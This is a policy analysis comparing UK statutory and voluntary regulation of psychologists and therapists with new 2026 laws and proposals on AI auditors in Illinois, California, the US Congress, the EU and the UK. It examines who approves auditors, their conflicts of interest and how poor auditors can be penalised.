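| Separate psychotherapists from counsellors on the register | 21% | 78% |
| Make no distinction between schools of therapy | 92% | 4% |
| Protect the title "psychotherapist" | 84% | 13% |
| Protect the title "counsellor" | 80% | 17% |
| Allow two years for grandparenting | 53% | 42% |
| Set the entry level for counsellors below a bachelor's degree | 23% | 74% |
| Set the entry level for psychotherapists at a master's degree | 33% | 65% |

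Like the psychologists, most respondents wanted the law to protect their titles but disliked the terms on offer. They disagreed mainly with each other, over whether to separate the two professions. Supporters of separation thought psychotherapists trained longer and in more depth, and that merging the professions would lower standards. Opponents answered that training varied widely in both, and that the group's own draft standards showed very little difference between them. Many respondents also objected that those standards rested on a medical model that did not suit therapy.

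A campaign contributed to the result, as a quarter of the responses followed a letter from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), and 87% of those opposed separation. The HPC counted each of these responses, whereas the year before, the Department of Health had counted 48 identical replies from educational psychologists as a single response. Counting each one made little difference this time, because about three-quarters of the other responses also opposed separation. Organisations were more favourable than individuals to the proposed standards, with 62% of organisations supporting a master's degree for psychotherapists, compared with 25% of individuals.

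The HPC still wanted to go ahead. Guthrie (2009), its director of policy, wrote in *Update on the potential regulation of psychotherapists and counsellors* that regulating therapists was necessary to protect the public, but that the government would decide. In December 2009 the HPC's council identified more work to do. The new government that took office after the May 2010 general election abandoned the plan in 2011 in favour of accredited voluntary registers.

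The UK Council for Psychotherapy (UKCP), which runs one of those registers, gives two explanations. In one paper, it says that its members were deeply divided and that the plan fell after the change of government. Another paper, *Statutory regulation*, describes a broader change of mind, in which officials stopped assuming that a statute was always the best form of regulation and began to ask how much regulation the risk justified. Timing probably mattered too. Psychologists had also objected to the government's terms, but their Order became law ten months before the election. Therapists were still arguing about the structure of their register when the election came.

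### How the voluntary registers have worked

The accreditation scheme opened in January 2013. By 2025/26 it covered about 135,000 practitioners on 28 registers, according to the Professional Standards Authority. At least a dozen of them cover counselling or psychotherapy, so a client has to find the right register before checking a therapist's name.

An organisation with an accredited register investigates complaints, approves training, publishes a code of conduct and checks that members remain fit to practise, much as the HCPC does. The UKCP says that the Authority judges it by standards very similar to those for statutory regulators, and that people can challenge its decisions in court.

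This makes the comparison with psychologists useful, since the two systems differ mainly in legal force. There is little evidence, however, of what legal force achieves. The UKCP says that some therapists keep practising after losing their registration, and that some do not tell their clients while others actively mislead them. This is credible, because the law does not stop them from practising and the UKCP has little to gain by admitting it. But the UKCP gives no examples, or figures for how common the problem is, and says it is still looking for evidence of how often unregistered and struck-off therapists harm people.

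Psychologists have a smaller version of the same problem. Struck-off psychologists and therapists can both go on seeing private clients, though the psychologists lose the right to use nine titles and the therapists lose none. A statute would have made the most difference where clients or employers look for a particular title, and much less where a client picks a therapist from a website without checking.

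Complaint numbers don't show which system protected the public better either. UKCP's *PCC annual report 2025* records the highest number of complaints UKCP had ever received and attributes this to several causes. Complaints to the HCPC were rising at the same time. Even a fall under one system would be hard to attribute to regulation, because psychologists and therapists differ in their training, their clients and how many of them work for the NHS, and any of these could affect how often people complain.

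### Why the UKCP is reconsidering

For years the UKCP took no position on statutory regulation. It reopened the question in 2025, after newspapers took up a campaign by Ella Janneh, who had won a civil case the year before against her therapist for rape and sexual assault. The UKCP expects that ministers are more likely to act in response to a scandal than to careful analysis, and it wants its own position before that happens. The Shipman murders had a similar effect on the regulation of psychologists.

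The UKCP also thinks the test has changed. In 2003 the HPC mostly asked whether a profession was ready for regulation. In a 2022 consultation, the government instead started with how likely clients were to suffer harm and how badly, then asked whether anything short of a statute would protect them. The government never published a response, but the UKCP treats these as the questions it would have to answer, and they don't include whether a profession wants to be regulated.

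The UKCP has set out four options for its members:

- **Regulation by the HCPC**, which would need the least new law but which many members opposed last time.
- **Statutory powers for the UKCP itself**, or for another body from the profession. This resembles the psychology council that the UKCP and the BPS proposed in 2006. The UKCP would have to separate its regulatory work from its work for members.
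- **A list of barred people**, with no register of approved ones.
- **Stronger voluntary registers**, which would still have no power over anyone who left or never joined.

The third option is aimed most directly at therapists who keep practising after being struck off. The government already plans a similar scheme for senior NHS managers, which it intends the HCPC to run. A scheme for therapists would not check their training, and could be used only after someone had done harm. If it barred people only from using certain titles, it would also repeat the main weakness of the 2009 Order, because a barred psychotherapist could start again under a different title. The scheme would therefore have to cover the work itself.

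## What do new laws require of AI auditors, and who checks the auditors?

In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. The audits begin in 2028, but no official will approve the auditors. California passed a law the same year requiring some auditors to register with the state, on a register that opens by 2029, but it does not require any developer to have an audit. A bill in the US Congress would require audits and license some of the organisations that judge developers' safety, but it had not left committee by September.

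California's governor signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates the auditor enrolment scheme that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed in 2025. Lawmakers renamed enrolment "registration" and widened the range of audits it covers (successive versions in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organisations" (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

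| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Large developers; the very largest would also have a risk assessment |
| Who may audit? | Any third party with demonstrated competence | Anyone on the state's register | Designated organisations, though others may still offer assessments | Any competent third party for audits; licensed organisations for risk assessments |
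| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | A state agency registers auditors but does not test them | The same agency, against published criteria | The Department of Commerce, for risk assessments |
| Which conflicts of interest does it bar? | Financial interests in each other; payment that depends on the result | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; some recent employees of the developer; job-hunting during the audit | Payment that depends on the result; control by the company under assessment | Financial interests, for audits; dependence on the AI industry, for risk assessments |
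| What happens to a bad auditor? | No penalty | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of designation | Loss of licence, for risk assessors |

### Illinois leaves the choice to developers

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have an annual audit starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the threshold, whichever is later.

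The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules about that plan, including the duty to follow it. The plan has to cover ten topics, but the developer decides what to promise under each. A developer with a complete but unambitious plan could therefore pass its audit every year.

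In Illinois, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of the most advanced models. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to written standards from recognised bodies. AI auditing has few such standards yet, so the auditor will have a lot of freedom to decide what the phrase means.

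The Act deals with conflicts of interest in two sentences. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The Act does not explicitly ban sending someone to audit a former employer, or ban auditors from negotiating for a job with the developer during the audit. But the report must list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts, which at least gives readers a chance to object.

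The state will find it hard to tell a good audit from a bad one. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact trade secrets and security details. The auditor has no duty to hand over its working papers. An official who suspected that an auditor had missed something would therefore often lack the evidence to prove it.

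Even with proof, the state could not penalise the auditor under the Act. Its civil penalties apply only to developers, and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General might argue that a developer who hired an incompetent auditor, or one with a conflict of interest, had failed to obtain the audit that the Act requires. That risk gives developers a reason to check an auditor's credentials. But the auditor, who has no register to be expelled from, could still take on other clients, much as a psychologist expelled by the British Psychological Society (BPS) before 2009 could keep practising.

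### California registers auditors

AB 1405 goes further than the psychologists' law by restricting work as well as titles. A psychologist who leaves the register of the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) can do the same work under another title. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency, a state government department, so an auditor who leaves the register cannot lawfully go on doing covered audits by calling them reviews.

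The restriction applies only to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm would have to register to check whether a developer had obeyed California's transparency law for advanced models, but probably not to test the same developer's model for a customer. The transparency law does not require an audit, according to the law firm Cooley, so until the state passes a law that does, the register will mainly cover voluntary audits.

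An auditor can join the register without proving its ability. It submits its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law requires no exam, approved course or minimum experience, and the agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. By contrast, psychologists joining the statutory register needed an approved qualification or had to satisfy assessors from their own field.

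AB 1405 requires each audit team to have the skills to do the audit competently. The agency can add its own professional standards, and it could make the register more demanding over time. As the law stands, though, the agency is likely to learn about an incompetent auditor only when someone complains.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency may investigate but does not have to. Before removing an auditor, it must explain why and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. The law gives the agency no power to fine auditors, and its investigation procedure covers only registered auditors. The law sets no specific penalty for auditing without ever registering, whereas misusing a psychologist's protected title with intent to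 deceive is a crime.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. They satisfy its rules on independence and reporting if they follow the standards of their own profession, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids regulating the same firm twice, and accountants have much more experience of working under a regulator than anyone else in AI auditing. But the Board's expertise is in accounting, so it may be poorly equipped to decide whether an accountant tested a model properly, though it may be well placed to judge conflicts of interest.

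Lawmakers loosened some of the rules before the bill became law. An earlier version, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law stops an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. The final law also drops an explicit ban on knowingly misrepresenting anything important in a report, though an auditor who did so would still breach the duty to report with objective and impartial judgement.

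Running the scheme could be expensive for such a small occupation. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the July 2025 version would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower estimate, each would pay $50,000 a year, whereas the Health Professions Council (HPC) charged psychologists £76. California will probably have to subsidise its register or run it more cheaply than the agency expected.

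### California designates expert verifiers

SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes these organisations as "super-auditors" who can judge whether a system does more than the legal minimum. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating them and the procedure for withdrawing that designation.

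Applicants will have to show their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of control by the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay the auditor market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Grounds for withdrawing a designation include misleading the agency, poor record-keeping, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

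The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers help write the criteria for the organisations that will assess them. But the agency makes the final decision, and it would struggle to write sensible criteria without people who know how the models work.

SB 813 does not require companies to hire a verification organisation or stop others from assessing risks. Designation is closer to the Professional Standards Authority's accreditation of voluntary registers than to a licence. An organisation that lost its designation could keep working, although AB 1405 would still require it to register for covered audits.

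CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. The change spares injured people from having to overcome a presumption based on a careless certification, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment.

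### Congress considers licences

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national licensing system in June 2026. Their discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would have let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license verification organisations to check whether developers obeyed the law and whether their safety measures were good enough. The Center would have set these organisations' qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest, and could have suspended or revoked their licences.

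IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft required audits twice a year and shielded verification organisations from some legal liability. The shield might have encouraged cautious firms to enter the market, but it would also have made it harder for people harmed by a negligent assessment to sue, so the Center's discipline would have mattered more. The section creating the Center's role would have expired three years after enactment.

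The draft met opposition within two days. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Obernolte and Trahan replaced it with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the House in July with four other members.

The new bill separates the two kinds of checking. It would require each large developer to have an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The audit provision sets requirements for the auditor very similar to Illinois's and does not mention a licence.

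Licensed organisations would assess whether very large developers had adequate safety plans. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over the same period. A plan is adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is much harder to judge than whether a company kept its promises, which an auditor can check against the company's records, because there is no agreed way to weigh a model's usefulness against a small chance of mass death.

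The Department of Commerce would grant a licence only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan for assessing models was adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if the organisation lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan, or let its methods become obsolete.

The department would also have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This is much stricter than the regulation of psychologists, as the HCPC does not strike a psychologist off because a client failed to recover. A rule tied to results would discourage verifiers from approving whatever a client wanted. It could also drive out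 careful firms, because even a good assessment can miss a danger that nobody yet understands.

The federal bill HB9925 would override state laws that place new duties on AI developers concerning third-party audits. It could displace the Illinois audit requirement, but AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall on auditors. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and had not advanced by 10 September, according to MLex. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

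Anthropic has circulated a different proposal in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the proposal, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. The proposal would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

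### The arguments over licensing

Fathom, which developed the idea of independent verification organisations and sponsored SB 813, argues that ordinary audits require too little. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom writes that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework", whereas independent verification would be "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The first phrase is unfair to Illinois, one of the states the article names, because Illinois requires an outside audit. Fathom's better point is that an Illinois auditor assesses the developer against a plan that the developer wrote.

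The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, values the flexibility of licensing organisations to judge safety plans "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Legislators cannot rewrite a statute every time developers find a new way to test a model, but a regulator can require verifiers to keep up. For this to work, the regulator's staff would have to know enough about AI to recognise when a verifier's methods were out of date, and the regulator would be competing with AI companies to hire such people.

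OpenAI wants Congress to write the rules. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in a company blog post quoted by MLex that federal policymakers could set "consistent standards for assessor qualifications, security, and access to highly sensitive information". Security is a good reason to vet auditors, since a careless one could leak a model or instructions for misusing it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in dealing with one national system instead of several state ones.

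Businesses mainly object that AI auditing is too immature. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association, called the field "nascent" in a 2025 letter to California legislators. The letter, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), cites a lack of comprehensive audit standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and resources to carry out audits. When the bills became law, the association's David London warned California against creating "a separate regime that adds fragmentation" while national and international standards were still developing.

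These complaints closely match the criteria the BPS had to meet when it applied to the HPC in 2003. AI auditors could not meet those criteria, so by that test they would have to organise themselves before asking for a statute.

But one of the association's complaints, that auditors lack rules of conduct, supports registration, because AB 1405 supplies some. The association's letter mainly argued against requiring companies to have audits, and AB 1405 does not require them. The association represents software companies that would pay for compulsory audits, so it has reasons besides the quality of auditors to want a delay.

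The Assembly committee replied that auditing firms appear once a law creates demand for them. It cited a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of hiring software, which had given rise to several such firms. The example shows that a market can form quickly, but checking hiring software for bias is a narrower task than judging whether an advanced model could escape its developer's control. California's register would list both kinds of auditor together, even though experience in one task does not establish competence in the other.

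Supporters and opponents of licensing also tend to mean different activities by "audit". Checking whether a company followed a written plan resembles work that accountants already do, and the case for licensing it is fairly weak, particularly if the auditor already answers to a professional regulator. Judging whether the plan is good enough requires rare expertise and gives one private organisation considerable influence over public safety. The FRONTIER Act reserves its licences for this second task, which seems the more sensible place to start.

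### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can carry out an evaluation itself or appoint experts, who must be independent of any AI provider.

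When the Commission appoints the expert, the developer cannot choose a lenient one, and the expert does not need to please the developer to get more work. The Commission can also stop using an expert who performs badly. But it appoints experts when it has a reason to look into a model, so most models may go a long time without such an evaluation.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for more routine outside testing. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign the code's safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The code describes the expertise and security an evaluator needs, but the developer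 chooses the evaluator, and no authority keeps a list of approved ones.

The exception for failed searches is a practical response to the shortage that the American trade association complained about. It also weakens the commitment, because a developer that offers evaluators little time or access may find few who want the job.

The EU approves some assessors of high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education and medical devices. These assessors are called notified bodies. A national authority checks each one's competence and independence before designating it, and can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. A notified body may not assess a system it helped design, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. This designation is the closest to a licence for AI auditors of any arrangement in force in 2026.

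The EU AI Act requires outside assessment for only some high-risk systems. Providers of most high-risk systems that aren't part of regulated products, such as systems used in hiring and education, can assess their own compliance. Notified bodies, the outside assessors, mainly handle certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

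Cooley compares the Illinois law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. Neither law licenses auditors, but the EU's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years running. Illinois could adopt similar limits without setting up a regulator.

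### Which regimes regulate auditors

AB 1405 and the EU's system of notified bodies regulate auditors, because a public authority can take away an auditor's right to do certain work. SB 813 is weaker, because an organisation can lose only the state's recognition. The FRONTIER Act would regulate those who assess the largest developers. Illinois, the Digital Services Act and the EU's code of practice set requirements for auditors, but the company chooses its own auditor and no authority has a register from which to remove one.

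The American laws are also poorly coordinated. Illinois audits begin a year before California has to open its register, and the registration form has no question about past complaints, so a firm that did poor work in Illinois in 2028 could join the register in 2029. If California later removed the firm, a developer could still hire it for an Illinois audit, because the Illinois Act does not require auditors to be in good standing anywhere else.

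## Would the bodies that speak for AI auditors divide in the same way?

The bodies that speak for AI auditors would probably divide too, but over a different question. The psychologists' organisations argued about which body should regulate people, most of whom were already on a list. The organisations with a stake in AI auditing have not settled whether to approve individual auditors, the firms that employ them or the methods they use. The UK offers the closest comparison because its government has asked several of these organisations to build a profession together.

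### The government's plan

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in September 2025. It covers AI assurance, the government's broad term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, which includes auditing. DSIT valued the UK's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, estimated that 12,500 people worked in it, and thought it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down.

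The minister's foreword to the roadmap cites more than 524 companies operating in the UK market, while the main text cites 161 UK-based assurance firms. The larger figure may include foreign companies. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, only about 80 companies specialise in AI assurance. A regulator could therefore oversee about 80 firms or more than 500, depending on whom the law covered.

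DSIT admitted that the quality of AI assurance services was unclear. Several bodies already certified people in AI assurance, but customers could not easily judge the certificates. None came from an organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks whether certifiers, laboratories and inspectors are competent. DSIT considered three ways to raise quality.

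| What would earn approval | How it would work | DSIT's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | People gain a certificate through training, or join a register after an assessment of their skills and experience | The field lacks agreed boundaries and training, so a regulated body would be premature |
| Processes | A certifier gives a quality mark to a method, such as a bias audit | Certification is slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
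| Firms | UKAS confirms that a firm works competently, impartially and consistently | Services vary widely, and few standards exist to judge them by |

DSIT decided to start with individuals, on a voluntary basis. It was encouraged that the UK Cyber Security Council had drawn up professional standards for another young technical field. Experience in cybersecurity also gave reason for caution about certifying processes. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

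DSIT overstated the case for starting with individuals. Nobody can test an auditor's competence without some agreement on what a competent audit involves, so immature standards make it hard to approve people as well as firms. But practitioners can agree on a code of ethics before they agree on how to test a model for deception. DSIT therefore asked first for a voluntary code, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from their clients. Certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditing, which DSIT considered relatively mature.

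The government also has a different motive for overseeing AI auditors than it had for regulating psychologists. Ministers regulated psychologists to protect the public and left the British Psychological Society to promote psychology. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants trustworthy AI assurance partly so that the assurance industry will grow and more businesses will adopt AI. The two aims are compatible while the scheme is voluntary, because credible auditors attract customers. They would be harder to reconcile if the same body had to remove firms from a market it was trying to expand.

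### The consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial period of one year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. The other organisations in the core group are:

- UKAS;
- the British Standards Institution (BSI), which develops standards and certifies against them;
- the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for measurement science;
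- the Chartered Quality Institute, a body for quality managers;
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society.

The group's remaining members are two independent experts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. The technology trade association techUK leads a separate industry advisory group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS leads on building the profession, while NPL and the government's AI Security Institute lead on measurement and innovation. techUK brings in companies that build assurance tools or buy AI.

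BCS lists five strands of work for the first year. Three will produce the code, the skills framework and the information requirements that DSIT asked for. Another covers data standards and compatibility with other countries' rules, and the last will recommend how to turn the field into a recognised profession. BCS describes a professional register as a "likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code, so even a voluntary register is not yet certain.

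The consortium was still drafting in late 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting on 28 September, says that work on the code, the framework and the information map is under way. Two months later, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) credits the consortium with driving work on the profession but names no finished product. This is unsurprising, since the consortium was halfway through its first year.

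The government's plan has had a more tangible result at NPL, which now has a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre gathered evidence on gaps in AI testing until 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*) and scheduled its launch event for 10 November (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*).

The core group includes no accountancy body and no firm that specialises in auditing AI, though they may have a voice as observers or through techUK. This is a major difference from psychology, where the BPS was run by psychologists and wrote the rules for its own members. In AI assurance, people who mostly set standards, accredit, measure or do research are writing rules for others. BSI is a partial exception because it sells audits of algorithms and datasets, which gives it a commercial interest in the skills framework it is helping to write.

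### What practitioners disagree about

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already studied how ready the field was to become a profession. With the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, it interviewed 15 people who worked on AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. A sample this small cannot show how common any view is, but the interviewees' disagreements are a good guide to what a regulator would have to settle.

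The interviewees agreed that auditors needed to understand technology, law and risk management, and that teams should do the work because hardly anyone had deep expertise in all three. A register of individuals suits this poorly, because a team could be competent even if none of its members could carry out an audit alone, and registered people could still work badly together. Approving firms would deal with this better, although DSIT chose to begin with individuals.

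The practitioners used the word "audit" differently. Several with experience in fields such as financial services wanted to reserve it for a review with defined standards, relationships and consequences. Others used it loosely because clients understood it. The practitioners also doubted that one set of skills would suit every system. One said that the methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

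Nearly all of them saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, but they could not agree who should provide it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, many suggested their own organisation, and the same happened when they were asked who should lead on standards. The BPS also thought itself the best judge of its members' training, but it had been accrediting courses for years and had only one much smaller rival, the Association of Educational Psychologists. Several organisations are making this claim for AI auditing, and none has a comparable record.

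The interviewees were wary of weak credentials. One auditor complained about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company could comply with some of its criteria by doing almost nothing or by doing a huge amount, and the auditor said you could "build a Walmart between the two". Experienced auditors might also see no reason to get a certificate, in which case holding one could become a sign of inexperience. The psychologists' voluntary register avoided this problem in clinical work because the National Health Service required chartered status for most posts, but AI auditors have no equivalent employer.

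Most of the seven recommendations from the two organisations are about building skills and standards:

1. Practitioners should separate the skills that all assurance work requires from those for particular settings.
2. Certification should consist of modular tracks, so that people can show what they specialise in.
3. Policymakers should promote relevant training.
4. Standards bodies should write general standards and more specific ones for different systems and uses.
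5. Efforts to build the profession should encourage companies that use AI, as well as those that develop it, to adopt assurance.
6. Standards and training should show clients how assurance serves both their business and their accountability to others.
7. The industry should develop strong professional norms and an ethical culture.

None of them calls for a statutory regulator. The study appeared in July 2025, when the UK and US governments were moving away from regulating AI, and the researchers expected customers to provide much of the pressure that laws would not. Illinois has since required the largest developers to be audited, which strengthens the case for the enforcement some interviewees wanted. Two suggested that regulators act against certified people or organisations that broke professional norms, and one proposed that UKAS oversee UK providers.

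### What each group would want from a regulator

BCS comes closest to the position the BPS held. BCS recommends requiring AI practitioners to register, ideally as chartered professionals. This would cover far more people than auditors, much as the BPS wanted the law to protect the whole title of "psychologist". BCS awards chartered status itself, so it would probably gain members. It welcomed DSIT's roadmap in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* as a reflection of its members' long-standing recommendations.

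Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, compared AI assurance with medicine and law in a speech to a Scottish technology conference. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* that she also conceded that the field's "boundaries are not always neat" and that career routes were still developing. Logan said four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. This is weaker support than the BPS had when it applied, because BCS's members range from students to executives and most don't work in AI assurance. The BPS had also asked its members three times whether they wanted a statute.

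The public seems to favour registration too. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, reported by the Engineering Council, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should register and meet independent standards, but only 50% thought an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding standards. The gap resembles the one in the 2008 consultation on psychologists, when statutory regulation had much more support than the choice of the Health Professions Council (HPC) to run it.

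The standards, accreditation and measurement bodies are more interested in firms and methods. When the consortium launched, BSI's chief executive stressed international standards, and the head of UKAS mentioned standards, competencies and compatibility between countries. The Chartered Quality Institute wanted to base assurance on established quality management, and NPL on rigorous measurement. These are launch-day quotations, which BCS published together, so they are polite and short on detail. Still, each organisation put its own speciality at the centre. UKAS already accredits organisations, so it would fit more easily into a system that approved audit firms than into one that disciplined individuals.

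NPL's interest could conflict with those of the other bodies. A qualified auditor at an accredited firm may still use a test whose results mean very little. Crick gives the example of a system that performs well on one dataset but has to work with different data and different human oversight elsewhere. If NPL is right that the methods are the weak point, approving people or firms too early would give customers misplaced confidence.

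Established assessment firms want rules they can already meet. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In September 2026 several AI companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, open methods and independent quality checks. These demands are sensible, but they would also handicap Schellman's less established competitors. Desai wants the signatories to help set these expectations, which would give developers a say in who is fit to assess them.

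American accountants have moved into AI assurance without waiting for a new profession to form. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that their institute, the AICPA, launched an AI assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in October 2026. The certification combines the accountants' existing examinations of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. The launch is evidence of what accountants want to sell, but only indirect evidence of how they want to be regulated. They would probably ask to stay under their own profession's rules, which California's law on AI auditors already allows for independence and reporting.

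Smaller specialist bodies have a different worry, which is that a statutory qualification could ignore their certificates and make them worthless. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. Their interest is close to that of the Association of Educational Psychologists, which wanted its members to join the new register without another assessment.

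Evaluators of the most advanced models probably care more about access to those models than about a title. Some staff of METR and Apollo Research, two such evaluators, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends much deeper access to developers' systems, though they do not necessarily speak for their employers. Such evaluators would have good reason to accept a regulator if developers had to open their systems to anyone on its register, but less reason if only a large accountancy firm could afford the regulator's paperwork.

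Access is also a problem for the AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews, and it took 17 days to restore access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that the institute help write the requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, with UKAS certifying the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit. The arrangement would be efficient, but the institute would be helping to set standards for firms while testing some of the same models they assess.

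The companies that build, buy and use AI would rather not have a new regulator for everything. In its November 2026 paper on essential services such as energy, water and transport, techUK argues that existing sector regulators are best placed to deal with AI, and asks them to publish shared expectations. It also wants "flexible certification pathways" for practitioners. The business psychologists argued similarly in 2008 that a health regulator was the wrong body to oversee advice to companies. techUK is more moderate, because it accepts regulation and objects mainly to concentrating it in one regulator.

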